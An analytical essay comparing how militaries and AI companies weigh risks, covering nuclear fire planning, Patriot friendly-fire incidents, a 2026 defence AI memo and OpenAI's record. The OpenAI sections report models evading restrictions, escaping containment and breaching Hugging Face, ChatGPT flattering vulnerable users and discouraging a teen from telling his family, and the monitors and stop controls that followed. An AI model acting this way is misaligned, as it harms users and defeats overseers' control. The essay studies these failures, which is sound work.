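In a hostile Physics Today review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire*, the physicist Zimmerman (2005) argued that planners left out fire because nobody could calculate it. Reliable methods for estimating mass fires did not appear until the 1980s. He saw the omission as government inertia, and he read Eden as alleging a conspiracy to hide the horror of nuclear war and buy more weapons. He also thought her example unfair because it used a low explosion, which makes fire look more important relative to blast. A planner would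 explode the bomb higher up to spread the blast.

In the letters that followed, Eden (2005) replied that she had argued against organizational interests as the explanation, and that Zimmerman had misreported the size and height of the explosion she described. Zimmerman (2005) apologized for the wrong figures and conceded that "perhaps" he should not have said she saw a conspiracy. But he still objected to the height, calculating that about 5,000 feet would make a fairer comparison with Hiroshima. Brode (2005) thought 1,500 feet was reasonable for someone trying to destroy the Pentagon's underground levels.

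The objection that planners had no method for predicting fire damage is weaker than it looks, because they had no way to predict blast damage in 1945 either and paid people to develop one. Brode, who spent the first decades of his career on blast, believes that equal early effort on fire might have changed how planners chose targets. According to Zimmerman, the book quotes Brode as saying that planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958. He has an obvious interest in that view, and it can't be tested. Still, the lack of a method can't explain why the military rejected a working one in the early 1990s.

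A better defence of the planners is that they were being cautious. An officer who must be sure of destroying a missile base should count only the damage he can rely on. If he leaves out fire and it comes, he has wasted a bomb, but if he counts on fire and it doesn't come, the base survives. The same omission is dangerous for anyone deciding whether to use the weapons at all. In 2002, American officials who wanted to warn India and Pakistan what a nuclear war would do to them used an intelligence estimate of 12 million deaths. That estimate probably understated the death toll, because it came from methods designed to guarantee destruction and so counted only blast.

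Caution would justify the omission only if fire is less predictable than blast, and scientists still disagree about that. Eden chose to treat the question as settled in Brode's favour and later acknowledged that this had risks. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) gives the planners more support. The report considers it unlikely that every detonation would start a mass fire. The traditional criteria it lists for a firestorm include light winds and at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and a study it cites put American cities at only 14 to 21. The threshold comes from the fires of the Second World War and may not be a physical limit. Large fires that spread with the wind also form more easily than firestorms. Even so, "may or may not occur" now seems a more reasonable answer than it does in Eden's account.

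Critics have also suggested motives for ignoring fire. Hughes, a historian of technology, wondered whether planners found firestorms too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would. Eden looked for signs of either and found none. She also rejected the idea that the Air Force wanted to justify more bombs. Zimmerman's own point that bombs were scarce in the early years supports her here, because planners had every reason to get the most out of each bomb, and ignoring fire worked against that.

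If Eden is right about the planners' motives, and if a doctrine like precision bombing counts as part of an organization's identity, the case is good evidence for premise 2, that identity affects which warnings get attention and resources. It gives little support to premise 3, because fire did not threaten the planners' view of themselves or give them reason to think their mission was wrong. They neglected fire because it wasn't the problem they had learned to solve, which is also why the Coal Board neglected waste heaps.

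### Pilots, ships and drones

Carl Builder, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Masks of War* (1989) that each American service has a lasting personality, which predicts its choices better than its official strategy does. In his account, the Air Force reveres technology and identifies with flying, the Navy reveres tradition and the independence of a commander at sea, and the Army sees itself as the nation's obedient servant. The Navy measures itself by its number of ships, the Army by its number of soldiers, and the Air Force more by the quality of its aircraft than by how many it has.

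Builder wrote before the United States had armed drones, so his book allows a fairer test than explanations devised afterwards. A service that identifies with flying should be slow to welcome aircraft without pilots on board, and to some extent the Air Force was. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained in 2008 that getting it to send more drones to Iraq and Afghanistan was like pulling teeth. The Air Force used trained pilots to fly and land its drones by remote control, while the Army let enlisted soldiers operate a similar drone that landed itself. But the Air Force also became the largest operator of big armed drones. Builder emphasised its attachment to advanced technology too, which would predict this equally well, so the identity he described can again explain opposite outcomes.

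The United States invested heavily in sophisticated remotely piloted aircraft and much less in cheap, expendable unmanned systems. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that service identities influenced these choices, together with beliefs that technology was about to transform war and that machines should spare American lives. Their explanation is more modest than Builder's, since identity is only one of several causes in their account.

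The Navy's choice of carrier drone shows why causes other than identity matter. In 2013 the Navy landed an experimental jet drone, the X-47B, on an aircraft carrier. It then dropped plans for a carrier drone that would scout and strike, and ordered one to refuel other aircraft. That left bombing to naval aviators, as an identity explanation would predict. But the Navy also had a shortage of tankers and was wearing out its fighters by using them to refuel each other, so it might have made the same decision even if identity had played no part.

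Identity also affects trust in machines, though experience may matter as much. In an earlier study, Schneider and Macdonald surveyed American troops who call in air strikes and found that they preferred aircraft with pilots on board when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Many of them belonged to the Army, so loyalty to pilots can't be the whole explanation. They may have believed that a pilot in the cockpit would better understand the danger they were in.

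### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, some American troops trusted the Army's Patriot system too much. Patriot detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them, and can fire at them automatically. On 23 March, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars and shot it down, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

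The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognizing radar-homing missiles were too broad. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a fuller picture of the sky, and the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

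A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for. In Iraq, however, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

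John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, was more critical. He found that tests had already revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that the Army neither fixed the problem adequately nor taught crews about it, and instead trained them to react quickly and trust the system. More control did not help much by itself, either. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders responded to the first shootdown by keeping launchers on standby. On 2 April an officer had a crew make its launchers ready, and the system fired because it was still set to do so automatically.

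In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi missile because of a timing error in its software, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Air defenders who remembered this would naturally worry more about failing to fire than about firing wrongly. The threat from enemy missiles therefore explains the emphasis on speed at least as well as institutional identity does. It doesn't explain the gaps in the training, because crews who knew about the false alarms could have defended themselves just as well against real missiles.

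### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, secretary of the US defence department (which now calls itself the Department of War), tells senior leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He does not estimate either risk.

Hegseth also doesn't define "alignment." AI researchers would take it to mean that a system pursues the goals its developers intended. If he means that, he is telling commanders to tolerate some danger that AI will misbehave. But in government memos the word often means agreement among offices and policies, and Hegseth uses "aligns" that way elsewhere in the document, so the sentence may be partly a complaint about slow committees.

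| Step | Moving too slowly | Unreliable or misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Throughout | In one ambiguous sentence |
| Measured | Speed of deployment, reported monthly for seven leading projects | No required measure of failures; benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| Staffed | The department's AI office and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" | No named officer or team |
| Able to stop a decision | The board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute | No new power to delay a system |

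One of the memo's seven projects will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another will give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He lists testing and certification among the areas where "blockers" hold up progress. A classified annex may contain safeguards, but if an organization wanted its staff to slow down after a failed test, it would probably tell all of them.

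Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports Hegseth's remark that the department now treats barriers in testing as "operational risks". Some tests do duplicate each other, and soldiers can die waiting for equipment. But the phrase reverses the usual idea of testing, which is that testers find operational risks. Under the 2026 strategy, AI testers who want a delay may have to argue for it every month, as people who wanted to postpone the Challenger launch had to do the night before.

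The US Defense Department's rules on autonomous weapons are more cautious. Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It doesn't ban weapons that choose their own targets. Systems that defend a base against missiles under an operator's supervision can skip the senior review. Patriot works in much the same way, though, and is the best-known example of such a system killing friendly crews.

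The directive is department policy, not law, and Hegseth's memo doesn't mention it or exempt it from the board's power to waive requirements. A planning tool that suggests targets may not even count as a weapon under the directive. Congress does require independent testing before major weapons go into full production, and the board can't waive that. But in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees such testing to fewer than 50 people, about half its earlier size, while the department has more people measuring speed.

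If Builder is right, we might expect the Air Force, Army and Navy to respond differently. The U.S. Navy has since announced its own AI strategy, which aims for an "AI-first" fleet and echoes Hegseth's "AI-first" fighting force. This is weak evidence, since services with similar slogans can differ widely in spending, but it suggests that a political appointee can at least change what a very traditional service says about itself.

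### Who may limit military use

In the same memo, Hegseth ordered officials to add an "any lawful use" term to AI contracts within 180 days. This set off the dispute in which the government stopped using Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

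On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

The department argues that elected leaders and their appointees, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. According to Eastman (2026) in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the department's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This fear is reasonable because a commander can't easily replace a planning tool in the middle of a battle, and a company that can change its model might also weaken it. Civilian control of the military is also central to how American officers see their profession, and giving a private company a veto fits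 badly with that principle.

Anthropic, whose stated mission is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, saw the danger in the uses themselves. Amodei argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. After losing in a federal appeals court, the company made a broader case in a petition for rehearing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes its warning that other American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

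The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a national security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

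Hegseth would apparently have kept Claude if Anthropic had accepted his terms by the deadline, so the danger he acted on was the company's power to refuse, not a fault in the model. The episode shows that the department can act on an AI risk within days when it considers the risk its own kind of problem. The evidence that it discounts other risks would be stronger if it had done nothing about an equally well-supported warning about unreliable models that week, but no such case is public. The department also had an interest in winning the dispute, since other suppliers were watching to see whether they could set their own limits.

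### Does a rival explain the ranking?

Fear of an enemy offers a simpler explanation than institutional identity for most of this ranking. Hegseth calls military AI a race, and if China could gain a decisive advantage by fielding better systems first, delay could lead to more deaths than a faulty model would. Any organization in that position might put speed first, whatever its identity.

Rivalry alone has not always produced that ranking, however. The US Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, at the height of the competition with the Soviet Union, and kept the programme's independent checks for the rest of the Cold War. The Navy had just lost the submarine Thresher, though, and preventing such accidents also preserved its ability to fight. When an AI model gives bad advice, there may be no wreck to investigate, so commanders may never learn what harm their haste has done.

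The defence department's policy has also changed while its main rival has stayed the same. In 2020, when China was already its main competitor, the department adopted ethical principles requiring AI to be reliable and governable, which included being able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. By January 2026 Hegseth was describing its new approach to "responsible AI" as a move from "utopian idealism" to "hard-nosed realism". AI had become far more capable by then, which made both falling behind and system failures more dangerous. The change of political leadership probably explains much of the new ranking. That is evidence against the threat from China as a full explanation, and equally against a lasting military identity, which should not change with an election.

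Fear of the Soviet Union explains even less about why American planners ignored nuclear fire. It gave them a reason to want destructive weapons, but no reason to study one form of destruction and ignore another. Burke and the planning staff faced the same enemy in 1960 and disagreed about whether to count fire damage. The best comparison would be with Soviet planners, who faced a similar threat without the American doctrine of precision bombing. If they also left fire out, the difficulty of predicting it would be a likelier reason than the doctrine. Eden asked a few retired Russian generals whether Soviet planners had counted fire. She once thought she had a clear answer, but it became confusing when she asked them to explain further.

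## OpenAI: harm to users and failures of containment

Comparisons between armed forces, nuclear plants and AI companies are hard to interpret because their costs and legal duties differ so much. Comparing two risks within one company avoids some of this difficulty, because the leaders and investors are the same. OpenAI has had public failures involving both harm to users and containment of its models. In 2025, reporters found that some people had suffered mental health crises during conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environments and into other organizations' systems.

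The identity explanation predicts that OpenAI would take failures of containment more seriously than harm to users. The company began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its machine-learning experts cared deeply about AI safety. They wanted artificial general intelligence to benefit humanity, and people with that goal worry about a model escaping its developers' control. Harm to a lonely person who chats with a model for many hours a day is a less obvious problem for a research laboratory.

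### Early warnings about users

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest account of the first failure, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff had been discussing emotionally vulnerable users since 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI was then selling developers access to its language model. One customer was Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts.

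Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. Some of her colleagues agreed that supplying models to Replika was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

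OpenAI began studying its users' emotional attachment only in 2024, when it introduced a more humanlike voice for ChatGPT. Outside testers had started thanking the chatbot more often, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that specialized in how people interact with computers. Together they analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month.

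The researchers had expected the voice to matter, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because people who were already lonely may have chosen to use it more. But the finding gave OpenAI a reason to be careful about any change that increased use.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI was by then trying to increase use of ChatGPT. In early 2023 it had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people opened it. Nick Turley, now head of ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

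That month, engineers made many versions of an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They chose the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and had some users compare them. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and flattered users too much. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that it praised absurd ideas, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. Staff traced the fault to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

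OpenAI took two days to withdraw HH, which had annoyed its most vocal users, and replaced it with the previous version, from late March. Chief executive Sam Altman publicly acknowledged that this version was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose its gains in science, maths and coding, so the model remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until August.

The comparison between versions could not have revealed the danger, because people who grow dependent on a chatbot come back every day, and the test counted that as satisfaction. OpenAI's Model Behavior team judged the problem soundly but had no score to set against the usage figures, much as Thiokol's engineers had too few measurements to stop the Challenger launch. OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid, though it removed persuasion from its safety framework that same month. It had no finished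 test for sycophancy, while Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had begun talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April. His parents sued, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits.

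ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, and some of them would have had a crisis whatever it told them, so the number of cases alone doesn't show how many it caused. The transcripts are stronger evidence because they record ChatGPT encouraging delusions and isolation.

### Research identity or growth targets?

OpenAI executives first noticed a problem in March 2025, when Altman and others received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The company had a team that investigated how people used its products. The team looked for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, as the law required, material that exploited children, but it did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

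All three of the team's targets involved people misusing the product. This focus may reflect the company's identity, since a company that expects danger from bad actors or future superhuman systems might well overlook users harmed by its current product. But legal duties and professional habit could have produced the same list at a company without AI researchers, because the law dictated one target and the other two are routine work for security staff at any large online platform.

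The dates help separate the effects of identity from those of growth. OpenAI didn't track ChatGPT's audience until 2023, so growth targets can't explain what it neglected before then. A research identity may explain why nobody followed up the Replika debate with a study of users, since researchers were more interested in what the model could do. But OpenAI had no mass-market chatbot before late 2022, so it had few users of its own to study.

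Anthropic's early test for sycophancy also weakens the case for blaming OpenAI's research identity. Anthropic was a research company too, and its researchers could treat flattery as an alignment problem because a model that seeks approval is not pursuing what its developers intended. OpenAI's researchers knew this argument, so their company's old research identity could have led them to a test as well. It is unclear why they took so long to finish one.

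Growth targets better explain the release of HH. A laboratory that didn't care whether people used its product would have had no reason to favour a version because it brought them back. Growth targets also better explain the decision to keep the March version, although its higher scores in science and coding would have appealed to researchers too.

Those targets came from OpenAI's hiring as well as from money. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. Turley had worked at Dropbox and Instacart and specialized in making products that people wanted to use. For someone with that professional identity, a returning user is evidence of good work. Researchers who asked why usage mattered were disagreeing with these colleagues about what kind of company OpenAI was. Premise 1, that members share an identity,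 therefore looks doubtful for OpenAI from about 2023.

### What the repairs achieved

In August 2025, OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5, which flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas. OpenAI said an October update made the model better at recognizing distress and calming conversations down. The company also began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, encouraged users to take breaks, and offered parents alerts if a child seemed to be planning self-harm.

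Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. It also suited its advice to the condition, whereas GPT-4o tended to give the generic advice to call a crisis line. But GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, and OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The company says it has since made them more reliable. The MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

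After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Because the sample dates from after the release, it can't show how much GPT-5 reduced either number.

Many employees wanted this work to succeed. When Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, described it to staff in June, people approached him at lunch to say how much it mattered, and some offered to help. But in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Altman announced that ChatGPT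 could be friendlier again and that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it, reversing the 2021 policy.

OpenAI's spokesperson defended paying attention to whether users return, saying that people come back to a useful product. But dependent users also count toward a target for daily users. The company had improved the chatbot without changing the incentive that helped cause the problem.

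### Models that got out

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes containment failures that began when some employees started using a model the company had built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one case, it posted results on a public website despite instructions to report them only inside the company.

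OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company withdrew access to the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also built a monitor that follows a whole task, because a series of steps can have a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI reran some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

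A more serious failure came in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well models with reduced safeguards could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to target it.

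OpenAI began responding to a security incident on 5 July, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On 20 July it published its account of the long-running model, which concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It announced the Hugging Face breach the next day. The investigation was still under way, but anyone who read the account on 20 July did not have the most important recent evidence against its conclusion.

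In a technical report on 26 August, OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind it had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI judged the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

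The identity explanation does not easily account for this, because loss of control was the danger OpenAI's staff were supposed to care about most, yet their concern did not make them act on its early signs. Normalization of deviance could explain the delay, if staff got used to models escaping containment without doing harm. Staff could also have missed the pattern because different teams saw different incidents and nobody had the job of comparing them.

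OpenAI tightened its controls after the July breach, but on 20 September another research model used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating three minutes later. Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

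### The dispute over trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and published an essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. In three and a half years at the company, he had helped build the system he criticized. He helped draft the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches.

Robinson criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake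 can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, 2026).

He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe, preventing reactor meltdowns, or helping a financial system grow without crashing. That detail appears in 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese report on the essay. OpenAI employs thousands of people, so he may have missed someone, but he oversaw a dozen safety reports and would probably have come across such a specialist if one had much influence over launches.

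Hiring reactor engineers would bring a different professional identity into OpenAI, though it wouldn't be enough, since TEPCO had plenty of them. A reactor engineer expects the operator to show that a system is safe before switching it on, whereas a software engineer is used to releasing a product and fixing the faults that users find.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," the spokesperson said, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI also pointed to tighter security in its research systems, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring.

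OpenAI had argued for iterative deployment in July, on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do and that test conditions never quite match real use. So the company gives a model to a few people first, watches it closely, and stops if something goes wrong. It then turns each failure into a test for later models. OpenAI found that the tests it built from the long-running model's failures led to safer behaviour in use.

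Releasing a model gradually works if failures are small, visible and reversible. The Hugging Face breach was none of these at first, and it happened during testing. Gradual release does not protect against serious damage that a model does before it is released.

The damage from failures can also grow faster than a company learns from them. Suppose OpenAI learns enough from each incident to halve the chance of another, but more capable models make the next one three times as damaging. The expected harm then rises by half. Nobody knows the real figures, and Robinson's argument depends on damage growing faster than safety improves. He had some evidence for this. In 2025 a bad release could hurt the people who used it, and in 2026 a model that OpenAI had no plans to release broke into another company.

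Robinson's comparison with reactors has a weakness that OpenAI identified a few days before he resigned. Engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail, but nobody has such a list for a model that doesn't exist yet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Ideally, this documentation would take the form of safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI warned that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

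Robinson accepted that the knowledge was missing. He wanted nobody to build much stronger systems until researchers had developed the science needed to be sure a model would behave safely when unobserved. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from existing models. If dangerous behaviour appears only in stronger ones, they would learn little by waiting, though waiting would also do no damage.

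Jan Leike, then head of alignment, had made a similar complaint about culture when he left OpenAI, saying that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Two senior people who resign more than two years apart with similar complaints are worth listening to, but their views may not be representative, because employees who are satisfied with a company's safety work seldom write essays about it.

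### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response to the breach went well beyond new tests:

- On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, as CPO Magazine reports, and held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the breach and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks.
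- From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it investigated the second escape.
- Around the end of September it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Constantin reports had failed the company's own safety tests.
- On 18 November it published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes new rules for every stage between training and public release.

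The November rules divide a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains frontier models without internet access and uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It monitors everything these models produce. If one reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and stops the job.

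OpenAI also built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September the stop took two and a half hours, but people may have spent much of that time deciding what to do, which a faster switch wouldn't shorten. The automatic stop is probably the more important change, because nobody has to persuade others before it takes effect.

These changes look like learning rather than normalized deviance under the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, because they followed new information about safety and made the rules stricter. OpenAI also gave up time and a finished product, which a company acting only for show would try to avoid. But it made the largest changes only after an outside company had been harmed, although its own staff could have seen the warning signs in the preceding weeks.

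Checks from outside the research teams have also improved. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk, published their own reports on the July breach, and in October they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the committee in September. He has warned of a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. The committee could serve the same role as SUBSAFE's independent technical authorities if it is willing to refuse an important launch.

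Employees may have received mixed messages about speaking up. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose making an incident public, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. But Bot Mutiny notes reports that, shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company has to protect secrets, especially about how its models escape containment. No report connects the dismissals with Robinson's departure, but colleagues could still conclude that raising a concern is risky.

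Premise 3 concerns warnings that contradict an organization's identity. The containment failures produced two warnings, only one of which contradicts OpenAI's. The first, that OpenAI's test environments leaked, fits a company that finds faults and fixes them, and OpenAI acted on it at considerable cost. The second, from Robinson, was that finding faults and fixing them is itself the danger. OpenAI has partly acted on this too, since it now wants safety documentation before training continues. But it had begun to do so before he resigned, and it still learns from employees' use of each model before releasing it to the public. The evidence that OpenAI discounted Robinson's warning because it contradicted the company's identity is therefore weak, particularly as his warning is also harder to prove than a leak.

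### The two risks compared

| Step | Harm to users, before April 2025 | Harm to users, after the failures | Loss of control, before July 2026 | Loss of control, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | By some staff, from 2020 | By executives and most staff | As a general danger from the start; specific signs from May 2026, not all acted on | By executives, staff and outside evaluators |
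| Named | Sycophancy listed as a behaviour to avoid | Public statements and figures | In the safety framework and research posts | In detailed incident reports |
| Measured | One study with MIT; no finished sycophancy test | Estimates of users in distress, tests of crisis conversations | Tests that missed long-running behaviour | Tests built from real failures, constant monitoring |
| Staffed | A tone team without the final decision | A safety team, outside experts on mental health | Alignment and security teams | The same teams with central controls and board oversight |
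| Able to stop a decision | Not in April 2025 | Unclear | Access to one internal model paused | Training stopped twice, a launch shelved |

OpenAI took both risks more seriously after a public failure, but only loss of control clearly reached the top of the scale. The identity explanation predicts this difference, but liability alone doesn't, because OpenAI faced wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT as well as possible claims from the organizations its models had entered.

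Cost could explain the difference even if identity played no part. A two-week pause in training is expensive, but the company can catch up afterward, whereas a less engaging chatbot may lose users for as long as it is on sale. OpenAI could also reasonably think that losing control of its models would be worse than harming a small share of users, in which case its stronger response to the containment failure would not show that it discounts harm to users. The two failures were also more than a year apart, and in that time models became much more dangerous and some states passed laws on frontier AI.

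Measurement may matter more than any of these. OpenAI released HH in April 2025 because the model scored well and the only objection was a team's unease. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after the model failed a test. If OpenAI had had a finished test for sycophancy, it might have stopped HH too. Identity could still have influenced which tests existed, since alignment researchers wrote tests for the dangers they studied, and for years hardly anyone at OpenAI studied how the product affected its users.

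OpenAI has continued to work on user harm. Its *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers from October 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced the company's support for a Californian bill that would require risk assessments and independent audits of companion chatbots for children. But this work is separate from the November rules. According to 日本時事新聞, those rules have investigators search released products for people involved in cyberattacks, biological weapons or copying OpenAI's models, and for models that misbehave. That list does not include users who are becoming dependent on the chatbot, and neither did the investigations team's list in early 2025.

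## What other AI companies say they are for and which dangers their rules cover

OpenAI's neglect of dependent users could be unique to OpenAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build similar models but describe their purposes differently. If identity shapes which risks a company takes seriously, each should struggle to address a different danger, the one that makes its own purpose look harmful.

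| Company | Purpose in its own words | Danger that should be hardest to admit |
|---|---|---|
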